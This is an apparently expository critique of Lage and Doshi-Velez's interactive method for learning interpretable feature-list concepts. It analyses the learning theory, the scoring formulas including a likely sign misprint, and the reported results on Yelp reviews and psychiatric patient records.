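Correcting a concept's value, as Koh and colleagues did for x-rays, fixes only that case. If a radiologist corrects a model that wrongly detected a bone spur, the model can make the same mistake on the next image. But when a psychiatrist accepts lorazepam as a feature of the anxiety concept, the concept's value changes for every patient who has taken lorazepam and has no other code on the list, whether or not the psychiatrist is right.

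### What each answer reveals

The "any of these" rule makes it possible to work out exactly what a user's answer reveals. Let S be the unknown set of features that belong to a concept, and let P be the set of features present in one patient's record. The concept applies to the patient if S and P have at least one feature in common. There are then four possible answers:

- The user accepts feature i: i is in S.
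- The user rejects feature i: i is not in S.
- The user says that the concept applies to the patient: at least one feature in P is in S.
- The user says that it does not apply: no feature in P is in S.

The hypothetical patient from the three-concept model has a record with four different codes: trazodone, generalised anxiety, lorazepam and an emergency visit. Each code may or may not belong to a given concept, which makes 2⁴ = 16 possibilities. If the psychiatrist accepts or rejects one code, 8 possibilities remain. If she instead says that the patient is anxious, 15 remain, because her answer excludes only the case in which none of the codes belongs. If she says that the patient is not overweight, the only remaining possibility for the overweight concept is that none of the codes belongs to it. That answer settles as much as rejecting all four codes individually, or all thirty if the record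 had thirty codes.

A positive label becomes more useful once other answers have narrowed the choice. If the psychiatrist has already ruled out three of the four codes for anxiety and then labels the patient anxious, the fourth code must belong to the concept.

Negative labels rule out common codes quickly but take longer to rule out rare ones, which are also the codes clinicians most need help with. If a code occurs in 1% of patients without anxiety, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that none of 100 such patients will have it. The psychiatrist would have to label about 300 of these patients to have a 95% chance of ruling the code out.

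This reasoning assumes that the user's labels follow the rule, and real labels often will not. Suppose the psychiatrist reads the chart of a patient who took lorazepam once, before a flight, and says that he is not anxious. If the program applies the rule strictly, it removes lorazepam from the anxiety list permanently. A program that learns from such labels has to tolerate exceptions, but then a negative label no longer proves anything about a single code. Still, the label contains information about how doctors use lorazepam, which she would never have given if the program had only asked her whether lorazepam belongs under anxiety.

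A higher threshold also weakens the inference. If anxiety requires a total count of at least 3, lorazepam can be on the list even if a patient without anxiety has one prescription for it. A negative label then shows only that the listed codes occur fewer than three times in total in the patient's record, so it rules out an individual code only if that code occurs at least three times.

### Membership queries and the efficiency claim

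In learning theory, a question about whether a concept applies to a given case is called a membership query. Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, defines it alongside several other kinds of question that a program can ask a teacher. She also uses the fact that, for rules without negation, which include "any of these" lists, a case with only one feature belongs to the concept exactly when that feature implies the concept. Accepting lorazepam thus amounts to saying that an imaginary patient whose record contains only lorazepam is anxious. The method needs the user to answer the question in this demanding sense, and a program could ask it in those words.

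Bshouty (2017) explains in *Exact Learning from an Honest Teacher That Answers Membership Queries* that learning an "any of these" list is the same mathematical problem as group testing. Robert Dorfman proposed group testing in 1943 as a way to find soldiers with syphilis. Laboratories could mix blood samples from several men and test the mixture, which would be positive if at least one of them was infected. A patient's record is like a mixed sample and each code is like one man's blood, so asking about a single code is like testing one man.

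When few men are infected, testing mixtures takes far fewer tests. Bshouty shows that finding up to d relevant features among n takes at least d log₂(n/d) yes-or-no answers in the worst case, or 72 for the 11 anxiety codes among 989 features. A simple strategy splits the features into halves, asks whether each half contains a relevant one, drops every half that gets a no and splits the rest again. This takes roughly 2d log₂(n/d) answers, here about 143, plus a smaller term that grows with d, while asking about one code at a time can take 989.

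By this count, accept or reject questions are an inefficient way to learn a list, although Lage and Doshi-Velez claim that they are much more efficient than labelling cases. The count assumes, however, that all questions take equal effort to answer. A laboratory can test a mixture of fifty samples as easily as one, but a psychiatrist who has to say whether any of 494 codes belongs under anxiety must look through all 494. The program also can't create real patients to fit its questions. Angluin raises this problem for x-rays of possible tumours, where it may be hard for a system to generate an image that shows only the features in question. She suggests that questions in a higher-level description language may then be more reasonable, and a question about a named code is a simple case of this.

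The method also needs less information than group testing provides. Every entry of A is zero until the user accepts that feature, so a negative label that rules out thirty codes usually doesn't change the list. Rejections and negative labels help only indirectly, by guiding later questions. The method progresses by finding features that belong. An acceptance identifies one in a single step, whereas a positive label doesn't show which of the patient's codes is responsible.

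Lage and Doshi-Velez compare their method with a sparse logistic regression fitted to labelled cases. The labels in their simulations come from the reference lists, so a negative label would justify ruling out every code in that case, but the regression doesn't do this. Some of the advantage they report may therefore come from how the regression learns rather than from the kind of question asked.

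Users can't report that a list is incomplete by accepting or rejecting features or by labeling single cases. They could do so by answering what Angluin calls an equivalence query, in which the program shows the user its whole rule and, if the rule is wrong, the user gives a case on which it fails. She doubts that human experts can answer such questions reliably and suggests checking the rule on random cases instead. If a list disagrees with the psychiatrist about more than 5% of patients, the chance that 59 randomly chosen charts reveal no disagreement is below 5% (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). Reading 59 charts takes work, but it would directly test how well the list matches the concept, including whether any codes are missing.

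Learning theory also offers some support for letting users decline to answer. Angluin and Slonim, in *Randomly Fallible Teachers*, show that a program with access to equivalence queries can still learn rules without negation when a random half of its membership queries go unanswered. A "not sure" button might therefore do little harm to learning, and it would have given the psychiatrist another option when judging type 2 diabetes. But their result assumes that the unanswered queries are random, and a psychiatrist's doubts will cluster on borderline features.

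The efficiency claim therefore holds only if judging a code takes much less effort than reading a chart and the user accepts enough of the proposals. In the psychiatric tests, only 113 of the 3,956 pairs, or about one in 35, are on the reference lists, so the user could expect to accept only about one of 40 proposals picked at random.

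## How the algorithm chooses which feature to propose

Random proposals would do even worse on the restaurant data. Lage and Doshi-Velez use 1,228 words from Yelp reviews and three concepts (mentions of service, pleasant ambiance and pleasant food texture), which makes 3,684 possible word-concept pairs. The user answers ten proposals per concept, or 30 in all. The reference lists contain 48 different words, three of which serve as seeds. With random proposals, the user would accept 0.37 of the 30 on average, and about 70% of runs would end with only the seeds on the lists. The final lists therefore depend almost entirely on how the program ranks the candidates.

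### The loop

The program in the preprint works as follows:

1. The user names one seed feature for each concept. The program enters the seeds in the matrix A and fits the prediction rule, f.
2. The program takes the first concept and proposes one feature that it has not yet tried there.
3. If the user accepts, the program adds the feature to the concept and refits f. If she rejects it, A and f stay as they are.
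4. The program records the answer and crosses the feature off the concept's untried list.
5. After a fixed number of proposals, the program moves on to the next concept and repeats steps 2 to 4.

The record already contains the answers that the seeds imply, including the rejections for other concepts, so these influence the first proposals.

Lage and Doshi-Velez's algorithm finishes one concept before starting the next so that the user doesn't have to keep switching between them. But it builds the first concept while all the others consist of a single feature, and it never goes back, so it can't reconsider a feature that would have become useful only once the other concepts were longer. In the psychiatrist's interview, the tool also let the user move a proposed feature to a different concept, so a good feature proposed for the wrong concept wasn't lost.

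### The predictiveness score

The predictiveness score estimates how accurate the whole model would be if the user accepted a proposed feature. In the preprint, the program adds each untried feature to the concept in turn, leaves everything else unchanged, and calculates the share of outcomes that the model predicts correctly.

The program does not refit f for each candidate, because that would require more than a thousand regressions per proposal. Without refitting, each proposal in the restaurant data takes about two seconds on one core of an Intel Core i7 processor. Lage and Doshi-Velez compare this with an earlier experiment on interactive topic models, in which participants could not complete their task when updates took more than ten seconds.

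Since f stays fixed, we can work out which features score highly. Adding a code to the anxiety list affects only patients who have that code and none already listed. In the interview model, it raises the sum that f passes through σ by 0.589 for each of these patients. A patient's predicted outcome changes only if this takes her probability past 50%.

Suppose again that a patient with none of the three concepts has a 40% chance of a prescription. Anxiety raises this to 55%, so the prediction changes from no to yes. A patient with insomnia is already at 57%, so the prediction stays yes. A patient with only the overweight concept rises from 35% to 49%, so the prediction stays no. The score therefore depends only on patients with none of the concepts. If 50 of them have the candidate code and 30 of those later received an antipsychotic, adding the code corrects 30 predictions and makes 20 wrong.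 In a training set of 5,881 patients, the net gain of 10 raises accuracy by 0.17 percentage points.

The score also depends on how well the seed predicts the outcome. If the seed barely predicts it, the concept's weight is close to zero, so no addition takes anyone past 50% and all the candidates tie. The score then can't help a user who starts with a sensible but unpredictive seed. Lage and Doshi-Velez excluded several seeds from their tests for this reason, and they recommend checking that the concepts and seeds are predictive before running the method.

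### Learned weights in the workshop version

*Human-in-the-Loop Learning of Interpretable and Intuitive Representations* computes the predictiveness score by gradient descent, a procedure that changes a set of numbers in small steps, each of which reduces the model's error. The program first makes one copy of the concept's list for every untried feature and adds that feature to the copy. For a given patient, copy m produces a value cₘ, which is close to 1 if the longer list applies to her and close to 0 if it does not. The program then blends the copies into one value for the concept:

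c̃ = Σₘ sₘcₘ, where sₘ = e^(vₘ) / Σₙ e^(vₙ)

The formula for sₘ, called a softmax, turns any set of numbers v into positive weights that add up to 1. Gradient descent adjusts v so that the blended concept predicts the outcome better, which shifts weight towards the most useful copies. After 200 steps with 32 cases each, the program uses the weights sₘ as predictiveness scores. These 6,400 cases are little more than one pass through the psychiatric training set.

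This version measures error by cross-entropy, which penalises a prediction more the further its probability is from the true outcome. If a patient received the drug, a code that raises her predicted probability of receiving it from 35% to 49% therefore reduces the cross-entropy but doesn't change the accuracy score.

Lage and Doshi-Velez acknowledge that the weights only approximate the improvement from each feature. If two sedatives pick out nearly the same patients, gradient descent may split the weight between them, so that both rank lower than they should. The brute-force score tests each addition directly. Dropping the preprint's count threshold helped keep those tests computationally manageable.

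When no addition would improve the prediction, both versions can avoid asking the user a pointless question. The workshop version includes one unchanged copy of the list in the blend. The program proposes only features that receive more weight than this copy, and if there are none, it makes no more proposals for the concept. The preprint uses a dummy feature that stands for "no change", and if the dummy ranks first, the program does not ask the user anything.

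### The acceptance score

A program that used only the predictiveness score would keep proposing features that the user rejects, such as "other insomnia" for anxiety. The acceptance score uses her earlier answers to estimate how likely she is to accept a proposal, on the assumption that she will give similar features the same answer. Two features count as similar if they tend to occur in the same records.

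Lage and Doshi-Velez measure this with Jaccard similarity, the number of patients who have both features divided by the number who have at least one. If 500 patients have the generalised anxiety code, 300 take lorazepam and 200 are in both groups, the similarity is 200/600, or 0.33. For counts, the usual extension divides the sum of each patient's smaller count by the sum of each patient's larger count.

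Jaccard similarity ignores patients who have neither feature, which is important when most entries in the table are zero. Suppose two codes each occur in 1% of patients but never in the same patient. The codes agree for the 98% of patients who have neither, but their Jaccard similarity is 0.

The measure puts rare features at a disadvantage. If the seed occurs in 20% of patients and another code in 1%, their similarity can't exceed 0.05, even if every patient with the rare code also has the seed. The score is therefore least useful for rare codes, where users most need help. The problem is less severe in the restaurant data because Lage and Doshi-Velez kept only words that occur in the reviews of 10% to 25% of restaurants, so the maximum possible similarity between any two words is at least 0.4.

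To turn similarities into a probability, Lage and Doshi-Velez use a Gaussian random field, a model that Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty (2003), in *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions*, developed for classifying data when only a few cases have labels. In one of their experiments, the cases are scanned handwritten digits. Each case is a node in a network, and a link of strength wᵢⱼ joins cases i and j, with stronger links between more similar cases. Every way of assigning values f(i) to the nodes has an energy:

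E = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ(f(i) − f(j))²

An assignment's energy E is high when similar cases have different values. The model gives each assignment a probability proportional to e^(−βE), so assignments with higher energy are less likely. The parameter β controls how strongly energy affects the probability.

Lage and Doshi-Velez apply this idea to features. The nodes are features, the link strengths are Jaccard similarities, and a feature's value is 1 if the user accepts it for the concept and 0 if she rejects it. The workshop version sets β to 1.

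Let s₊ be the sum of a candidate's similarities to the accepted features and s₋ the sum of its similarities to the rejected ones. If the user accepts the candidate, its value is 1, so it differs only from the rejected features and the energy is s₋/2. If she rejects it, it differs only from the accepted features and the energy is s₊/2. The probabilities of the two answers must add up to 1, so

P(accept) = e^(−s₋/2) / (e^(−s₋/2) + e^(−s₊/2)) = σ(s₊/2 − s₋/2)

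The last step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(−s₋/2). This gives the logistic function σ of half the total similarity to accepted features minus half the total similarity to rejected ones. If lorazepam has a total similarity of 0.40 to the accepted features and 0.05 to the rejected ones, the probability is σ(0.175), or about 0.54.

These probabilities are poor estimates of how often users accept proposals. A feature that shares no patients with any judged feature gets 0.5, although only about one pair in 35 is on the psychiatric reference lists. But the program needs only the order of the candidates, which depends on s₊ − s₋ alone, so changing β would not affect it.

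The order depends on normalising over the two answers for each candidate. The workshop paper does not specify what the normalising constant in its formula covers. If the constant were the same for all candidates, the score for acceptance would be proportional to e^(−s₋/2), so the accepted features would have no influence on it, contrary to Lage and Doshi-Velez's description.

Because the similarities are summed, the effect of rejections can also build up. Suppose a common code has a similarity of 0.40 to the accepted features and 0.10 to each of eight rejected ones. Its acceptance probability is σ(−0.2), or 0.45, so it ranks below a code that shares nothing with any of these features. Since users reject most proposals, codes that overlap slightly with everything rank lower as the session goes on.

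The score seems to have worked as intended at least once in the interview. After the psychiatrist accepted clonazepam for anxiety, the program proposed lorazepam, a drug of the same class.

### A missing minus sign

The formula for the acceptance score in the preprint has neither the minus sign nor the normalising constant of the workshop version:

exp(½ Σ J(xᵢ, xᵢ′)(intuitᵢⱼ − intuitᵢ′ⱼ)²)

Here J is the Jaccard similarity, "intuit" is the record of answers, and the sum covers the features the user has already judged for the concept. Taken literally, the formula favours features that resemble the rejected ones. With the normalisation, lorazepam's probability in the example would be 0.46 instead of 0.54.

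The missing minus sign is almost certainly a misprint, since Lage and Doshi-Velez describe the opposite behaviour in the surrounding text. But a programmer who copied the formula would get the ranking backwards. Elshawi and Al-Mallah adapt the method in *Interpretable Local Concept-based Explanation with Human Feedback*. They combine the scores differently, but also print the formula without the minus sign. The formula alone doesn't show whether their program has the same error.

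### Combining the two scores

The program first makes a shortlist of the k untried features with the highest predictiveness scores. It then proposes the feature on the shortlist with the highest acceptance score. The table shows invented numbers for an anxiety concept whose model currently has an accuracy of 59.5%:

| Candidate | Accuracy if added | Similarity to accepted features | Similarity to rejected features | Probability of acceptance |
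|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission | 60.4% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Other insomnia | 60.3% | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Lorazepam | 60.1% | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Clonazepam | 59.8% | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

With k = 3, the program proposes lorazepam. Clonazepam has a slightly higher acceptance score but is not on the shortlist. With k = 1, only predictiveness counts and the program proposes hospital admission. With k = 4, only acceptance counts and it proposes clonazepam.

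The shortlist gives the acceptance score more influence than multiplying the two scores would, without requiring the acceptance probabilities to be accurate. A more obvious method would be to multiply each candidate's gain in accuracy by its probability of acceptance, which gives the expected gain from asking. But the probabilities are all so close to 0.5 that the product would depend mostly on predictiveness. Here, hospital admission would be chosen with 0.9 × 0.49 = 0.44, against 0.6 × 0.54 = 0.32 for lorazepam.

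Lage and Doshi-Velez set k to 5% of all features, which is about 61 words in the restaurant data and 49 codes in the psychiatric data. They chose this value in advance because it seemed neither too restrictive nor too broad. Tuning k would have required a set of cases with known concepts, which a real user would not have.

The rule also affects when the algorithm chooses the dummy feature. Lage and Doshi-Velez do not specify the dummy's acceptance probability. If the program treats the dummy as a column of zeros, it has no similarity to any feature, so its acceptance probability is 0.5. The algorithm would then choose it only if it was on the shortlist and every other shortlisted feature resembled the rejected features more than the accepted ones.

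### A toy example where each score fails alone

Lage and Doshi-Velez built an artificial data set to show why the program needs both scores. Each concept consists of two pairs of features. The features within a pair nearly always occur together, but the two pairs are unrelated, much as one condition can affect two separate groups of patients. Two of the concepts also have a similar effect on the outcome, as anxiety and insomnia might.

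Each pair of features comes from a hidden value that is 1 in a quarter of the 10,000 cases. Each feature copies that value but has a 5% chance of flipping it. Features from the same pair therefore have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.71, while unrelated features have a similarity of about 0.16.

In one example, a concept has a yellow pair and a green pair of features, and one yellow feature is the seed. The user answers four proposals, so the program can find all three missing features only if at most one proposal is wrong.

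If the program uses only the acceptance score, it finds the other yellow feature immediately. After that, the score doesn't favor the green features over those of other concepts, because none of these features resembles anything accepted so far, so the program may miss both green features.

If the program uses only the predictiveness score, it first proposes a green feature. That feature adds about 20% of all cases to the concept, while the second yellow feature would add less than 5%. The program then proposes both features of a cyan pair, which belongs to the other concept with the same effect on the outcome, and the user rejects both. Its fourth and last proposal is the second green feature, so it never proposes the second yellow one.

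When the program uses both scores, a single rejection of one cyan feature gives the other a low acceptance score, and the program returns to proposing the features that belong to the concept.

Over 20 runs, the three versions gave these results, where concept accuracy is the share of cases in which the learned concept and the true concept agree:

| Ranking | Concept accuracy | Downstream accuracy |
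|---|---|---|
| Both scores | 0.994 | 0.990 |
| Predictiveness only | 0.978 | 0.966 |
| Acceptance only | 0.892 | 0.858 |

The mistakes differ in how many cases they mislabel. Leaving out the second yellow feature mislabels only about 3% of cases, because the first one covers most of the same cases. Leaving out the whole green pair mislabels about 22%. This difference probably explains why the acceptance score performs so much worse on its own.

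The example proves that both failures can happen, but Lage and Doshi-Velez designed it to produce them. The outcome also follows the same kind of model that the program fits, so the program can predict almost perfectly if it finds all the right features.

### The ranking on real data

The choice of ranking matters much less on real data. The workshop version compares the rankings over 25 runs with different seeds and a simulated user, for three restaurant concepts and seven psychiatric ones. The "accepted" columns below exclude the seeds.

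| Ranking | Yelp: downstream | Yelp: concept | Yelp: accepted of 30 | Psychiatric: downstream | Psychiatric: concept | Psychiatric: accepted of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictiveness only | 75.0% | 77.5% | 1.9 | 60.6% | 80.7% | 6.9 |
| Acceptance only | 74.7% | 81.3% | 6.7 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 29.8 |
| Shortlist by predictiveness, then acceptance | 75.6% | 80.6% | 5.1 | 60.4% | 81.1% | 20.0 |
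| Shortlist by acceptance, then predictiveness | 75.9% | 80.1% | 4.6 | 60.4% | 81.7% | 15.4 |
| Oracle | 75.1% | 80.8% | 6.1 | 61.6% | 85.0% | 29.8 |

Apart from the oracle, the rankings differ by at most 1.2 points in downstream accuracy. In the psychiatric data, they are within half a point of each other, and predictiveness alone does slightly better than the proposed method. Each average there is uncertain by about 0.2 points, so these gaps could easily be due to chance. Concept accuracy differs clearly only in the restaurant data, where predictiveness alone is about three points below the proposed method.

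The differences are small partly because the simulated user never accepts a wrong feature, so the lists produced by different rankings differ only in which correct features they leave out. A real user might accept borderline features, as the psychiatrist did for "overweight". The ranking would then also affect how far a concept drifts, because it determines which borderline features the user sees.

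The number of accepted proposals varies far more. In the psychiatric tests, the user accepts about one proposal in ten when the program ranks features by predictiveness alone, two in seven when it uses the proposed method, and three in seven when it ranks by acceptance alone. Lage and Doshi-Velez argue that users will lose interest in a program that rarely makes a relevant suggestion, even if its final accuracy is good. This may be the best argument for using the acceptance score, although nobody tested whether users lose interest.

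In the preprint, Lage and Doshi-Velez repeat the comparison with shortlists of 1%, 5%, 10% and 25% of the features and report more favourable results. All the combined rankings have higher downstream accuracy than either score alone, except the 25% shortlist by predictiveness, which performs about as well as the single scores. In the restaurant data, the 5% shortlist by predictiveness has the highest concept accuracy.

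The preprint also describes the acceptance-only ranking as having "much lower" downstream and concept accuracy. This is hard to reconcile with the workshop results, where that ranking matches or slightly exceeds the proposed method on concept accuracy. The two versions differ in the count threshold, the predictiveness score and the number of psychiatric concepts, any of which might explain the discrepancy. The preprint charts this comparison without exact figures, so the size of the gap is unclear.

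The oracle is a program that is given the user's decisions in advance. It proposes the most predictive feature if the user will accept it, and otherwise the feature with the highest acceptance score. In the psychiatric data, its concept accuracy is almost four points higher than the proposed method's, so a better model of the user could still improve the lists. But in the restaurant data, its downstream accuracy is slightly lower than the proposed method's.

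A ranking could outperform this oracle. If the most predictive feature is unacceptable, the oracle switches to the acceptance score instead of looking for the most predictive feature that the user would accept. Even a program that always found that feature might not build the best list, because it would choose one feature at a time and a good set can include features that look weak on their own.

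### Features that never share a record

Lage and Doshi-Velez justify using Jaccard similarity by suggesting that doctors use synonymous codes somewhat interchangeably over a patient's history, so synonyms would often occur in the same record. But some features belong to the same concept because one can replace another, and others apply to different groups of people, so these features may not often occur together.

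For example, the reference list for "female" includes a hospital billing code for an uncomplicated vaginal delivery, which is one of the possible seeds, and the diagnosis code for postmenopausal bleeding. Hardly any woman will have both codes within two years, so their similarity is close to zero. The acceptance score therefore can't connect them directly, although a clinician would immediately see that both belong on the list.

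Drugs that replace each other cause the same problem. Suppose 1,000 patients have the generalised anxiety code, and 300 of them take lorazepam while a different 300 take clonazepam. The two drugs have a similarity of 0, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the diagnosis. If lorazepam is the seed and clonazepam has a similarity of 0.05 to one rejected feature, clonazepam's acceptance probability is 0.49, so it ranks below a code that shares no patients with any judged feature.

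Once the user accepts the diagnosis, clonazepam's probability rises to 0.53, because the diagnosis connects the two drugs. But the program has to propose the diagnosis first. Zhu and colleagues avoid this restriction by letting labels spread through unlabelled nodes. Each unlabelled node's value is the average of its neighbours' values, weighted by similarity.

They also explain this value with a random walk. The walk starts at clonazepam and moves between neighbouring features, more often to similar ones, until it reaches a feature that the user has judged. The value is the probability that the walk ends at an accepted feature. If the diagnosis also has a similarity of 0.05 to the rejected feature, the value for clonazepam is 0.65, even before the user has seen the diagnosis. Lage and Doshi-Velez's formula includes only features that the user has already judged, so a label affects another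 feature only through the direct similarity between the two.

The predictiveness score partly compensates for this. A code that never occurs with the listed ones adds only new patients to the concept, so it can have a large effect on accuracy and reach the shortlist. But the shortlist can contain up to 48 other codes, and the algorithm first proposes any that resemble an accepted feature more than they resemble the rejected ones, so it may not propose this code within ten proposals.

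The similarity between words also depends on how the data are grouped. Each row of the restaurant data combines all the reviews of one restaurant. Most reviewers probably write either "ambience" or "ambiance", but both spellings can occur in the same row because different people wrote the reviews. If each review had its own row, the similarity between the spellings would be much lower. But combining reviews also makes unrelated words look similar, because the row for a restaurant with hundreds of reviews will contain many of them.

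Research on ordinary text partly supports the assumption. Moraliyski and Dias, in *One Sense Per Discourse for Synonym Detection*, cite evidence that synonyms occur in the same texts more often than chance would predict. But they expected a general collection of texts to contain too few documents that use both words of a pair several times each, so they searched the web for the pairs and built their own collection of nearly 16,000 documents.

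An alternative is to compare the contexts in which two words occur, which works even if the words never occur together. Moraliyski and Dias compared nouns by the verbs they appear with and tested this on 23 multiple-choice questions about synonyms. Using one of their measures on contexts from the whole collection, they got 15 questions right, whereas guessing would get about six. They got 21 right when they combined this with a comparison inside documents that contained both words.

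For patient records, the equivalent would be to compare two codes by the other codes their patients have. Lorazepam and clonazepam would then look similar even if no patient took both, because patients on either drug tend to have anxiety diagnoses. But insomnia codes would also look more like anxiety codes, because many patients have both conditions, and the user would have to reject more insomnia codes. Zhu and colleagues warn that in their own method, too, similarities in the data may not match the categories someone wants to learn.

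## Tests with simulated users

Lage and Doshi-Velez's main tests compare their method with other ways of learning concepts and with models that use no concepts. In these tests, a simulated user accepted or rejected the proposals.

### The two prediction problems

In the restaurant data, the task is to predict from the words in a restaurant's Yelp reviews whether its average rating is good (at least four stars) or bad (at most two). The data set has 7,496 restaurants, each with at least five reviews, and 1,228 words. The psychiatric task is again to predict antipsychotic prescriptions for the 9,802 patients with depression. In both data sets, Lage and Doshi-Velez removed cases until the two outcomes were equally common, so random guessing would be right half the time. They used 60% of the cases for training, 20% for validation and the remaining 20% (about 1,499 restaurants or 1,960 patients)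 for testing.

Lage wrote the reference lists, with advice from a psychiatrist on the medical ones. The restaurant lists have 23 words for mentions of service, 16 for pleasant ambiance and 9 for pleasant food texture. The simulated user consults the reference lists to answer proposals, and the concept accuracy score compares the learned concepts with the same lists, so the tests don't show whether the lists capture anyone's actual concept.

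As in the comparison of rankings, the results are averages over 25 runs with different seed features and ten proposals per concept.

### The competing methods

Two of the competing methods also learn concepts from a user. The first uses active learning, in which the program chooses the cases that the user labels. Lage and Doshi-Velez took the idea from Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2009), in *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*. Their system, CueFlik, let people teach an image search engine a concept such as "product photo" by picking images that did or did not fit. Amershi and colleagues criticise active learning for treating a person as an infallible source of labels. Because an earlier CueFlik study had found no effect from showing people the images the program was least certain about, they looked for images that give an overview of what the program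 has learned so far.

The version in Lage and Doshi-Velez's tests has no such display. It fits a sparse logistic regression for each concept, with about as many features as their own method uses. To choose the next case to label, it draws 100 random candidates, retrains with each one's true label and picks the candidate that most improves downstream accuracy. A real program could not do this, because it would not have the candidates' labels yet.

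This advantage may matter less than a disadvantage in the starting data. The program labels every training case that contains the seed feature as positive and adds one random negative case. A restaurant word occurs in 10% to 25% of restaurants, so a run starts with roughly 450 to 1,100 positive cases and one negative, an imbalance that few people would choose when teaching a program a concept. After ten more labels, there are at most eleven negatives.

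The choice of cases also favours words that predict the outcome over words that describe the concept. In the run with the highest concept accuracy, the words with the five largest coefficients for pleasant ambiance were "garbage", "receipt", "macdonalds", "cozy" and "comfortable". The first three may well help predict a restaurant's rating, but they do not describe its ambiance.

The more recent *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) selects labels differently. Its model predicts which of two responses people will prefer, using concepts such as helpfulness and correctness. The system requests the concept labels with the highest expected information gain, meaning those that should reduce the model's uncertainty most. This made concept learning more efficient than in the baselines, without making the preference predictions less accurate. Nobody has compared a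 strategy like this with accept or reject feedback on features.

The second competitor is an anchor topic model from *Labeled Anchors and a Scalable, Transparent, and Interactive Classifier* (Lund, Cowley and colleagues, 2018). An anchor is a word that indicates only one topic. *Recent Advances in Text Analysis* (2024) gives "gunshot" for crime and "Nasdaq" for finance as examples. For every word, the program records which other words occur in the same documents. It then approximates each word's record by a blend of the anchors' records. If the record for "waiter" is 70% service anchor and 30% ambiance anchor, an occurrence of "waiter" has a 70% chance of belonging to the service topic.

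Good anchors are often obscure words, because familiar ones tend to occur in several topics. Lund and colleagues therefore let users combine words into one anchor by taking the harmonic mean of the words' records, which stays close to the smaller value. If one word occurs with "tip" at a rate of 0.40 and another at 0.02, the harmonic mean is 0.04, whereas the ordinary mean is 0.21. The combined anchor keeps mainly what its words have in common. The program also treats the outcome as an extra word in each training document, so the topics reflect the outcome too.

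In the tests, the program proposes the most probable word in a topic as an additional anchor. A rejected word goes to one of the "irrelevant" topics, which absorb everything the concepts do not cover. There are five irrelevant topics for every concept, for a total of 18 topics for the restaurants and 24 for the patients.

To calculate concept accuracy, Lage and Doshi-Velez count a concept as present if its topic makes up more than 10% of a document. With 18 topics, the average share is only 5.6%. The reference list for service needs only one matching word, so a restaurant whose reviewers mention a waiter once would count as positive. A topic model could assign that word to the right topic and still give the topic less than 10% of the document. Some of the topic model's errors may therefore come from this cutoff.

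The other three competitors use no concepts. One is a sparse logistic regression on the raw features, with about as many non-zero weights as there are concepts. Another is a neural network with a single hidden layer, which has as many units as there are concepts. The last is a random forest, which combines the predictions of 200 decision trees.

### The preprint's results

The preprint gives these averages on the test cases:

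| Model | Yelp: downstream | Yelp: concept | Psychiatric: downstream | Psychiatric: concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject on features | 78.0% | 70.7% | 60.6% | 77.8% |
| Case labelling | 75.3% | 61.2% | 58.1% | 59.8% |
| Anchor topic model | 81.1% | 59.6% | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| Sparse logistic regression | 69.6% | – | 58.8% | – |
| Neural network | 90.9% | – | 63.5% | – |
| Random forest | 93.5% | – | 67.0% | – |

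The method's concept accuracy is higher than the next best method's by 9.5 points for restaurants and 13 points for patients. The standard errors are at most 1.3 points, so these gaps can't be due to chance. The starting data for case labelling and the 10% cutoff for topics might explain part of the gaps.

The comparison stops at ten answers per concept, so it does not show whether the regression would catch up with more labelled cases, or how many it would need.

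The topic model predicts restaurant ratings three points better than the method. On the psychiatric data, its lead of half a point is too small to matter. Both competitors have an advantage here because they pass probabilities to the prediction rule, f, while the list concepts are always 0 or 1.

The random forest predicts much better than any model that uses concepts. Guessing would achieve 50%. The forest improves on that by 43.5 points for restaurants and 17.0 points for patients, while the method improves on it by 28.0 and 10.6 points, a little under two thirds as much in both cases. The psychiatric outcome is hard for every model to predict, which limits how far the method can fall behind the forest on the patient data.

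Comparison with the neural network helps show why the concept model loses accuracy. For the restaurants, the network, like the concept model, reduces 1,228 words to three numbers before predicting, yet it is right 90.9% of the time. Three numbers are therefore enough for good predictions. However, the network can give every word its own weight in each of its three hidden units, and the units can take any value between 0 and 1. The concept model has to predict from three yes-or-no answers about service, ambiance and texture, which leave out price, hygiene and whether the food tasted good.

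### What a concept accuracy of 70.7% means

Neither version of the paper specifies how it derives labels from the reference lists. For the preprint, the natural assumption is that the reference lists follow the same rule as the learned lists, so a concept applies if any listed feature occurs. The simulated user never accepts a feature outside the reference list, so a learned list contains only features from that list. Under this assumption, a learned list can't apply to a case unless the reference list does too, so every error is a missed case.

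For the restaurants, the errors make up 29.3% of all restaurant-concept pairs. With 1,499 test restaurants and three concepts, that is about 1,320 missed cases out of 4,497. For the patients, it is about 1,740 out of 7,840.

A more useful figure would be the share of true cases that the learned lists find. It can't be higher than 70.7% for the restaurants, because the missed cases are 29.3% of all pairs and so at least 29.3% of the positive ones. The exact figure depends on how often the reference concepts apply, which Lage and Doshi-Velez don't report. The table shows three possibilities:

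| Pairs to which the concept truly applies | True cases found | Accuracy of always answering "present" | Accuracy of always answering "absent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 27% | 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 51% | 60% | 40% |
| 80% | 63% | 80% | 20% |

In the last row, a program that applied every concept to every restaurant would beat the method without any user feedback. This is a realistic possibility for the service concept. If its 23 words were independent and each occurred in 10% of restaurants, 91% of restaurants would contain at least one of them (1 − 0.9²³). The real share is probably lower, because the words are concentrated in restaurants with many reviews. Without knowing the real share, readers can't tell whether 70.7% is a good score.

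The preprint shows the word lists learned in the restaurant run with the highest concept accuracy. Ambiance has five words: "comfortable", "welcoming", "vibe", "casual" and "ambiance". Texture has three. "Mention of service" has only "reservation", so it gained no words from its proposals. It misses every restaurant whose reviewers discuss waiters, managers or cashiers but never a reservation.

The way the program ranks proposals may explain this. It keeps the weights in f fixed while scoring candidates, so a new word helps only if it is associated with the outcome in the same direction as the seed. People who mention reservations are probably writing about more expensive restaurants, which would give the concept a positive weight. Reviewers may mention the manager mostly when something has gone wrong. Adding "manager" to the concept would then make the predictions worse, and the program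 would rank it low, even though it relates to service as much as "reservation" does.

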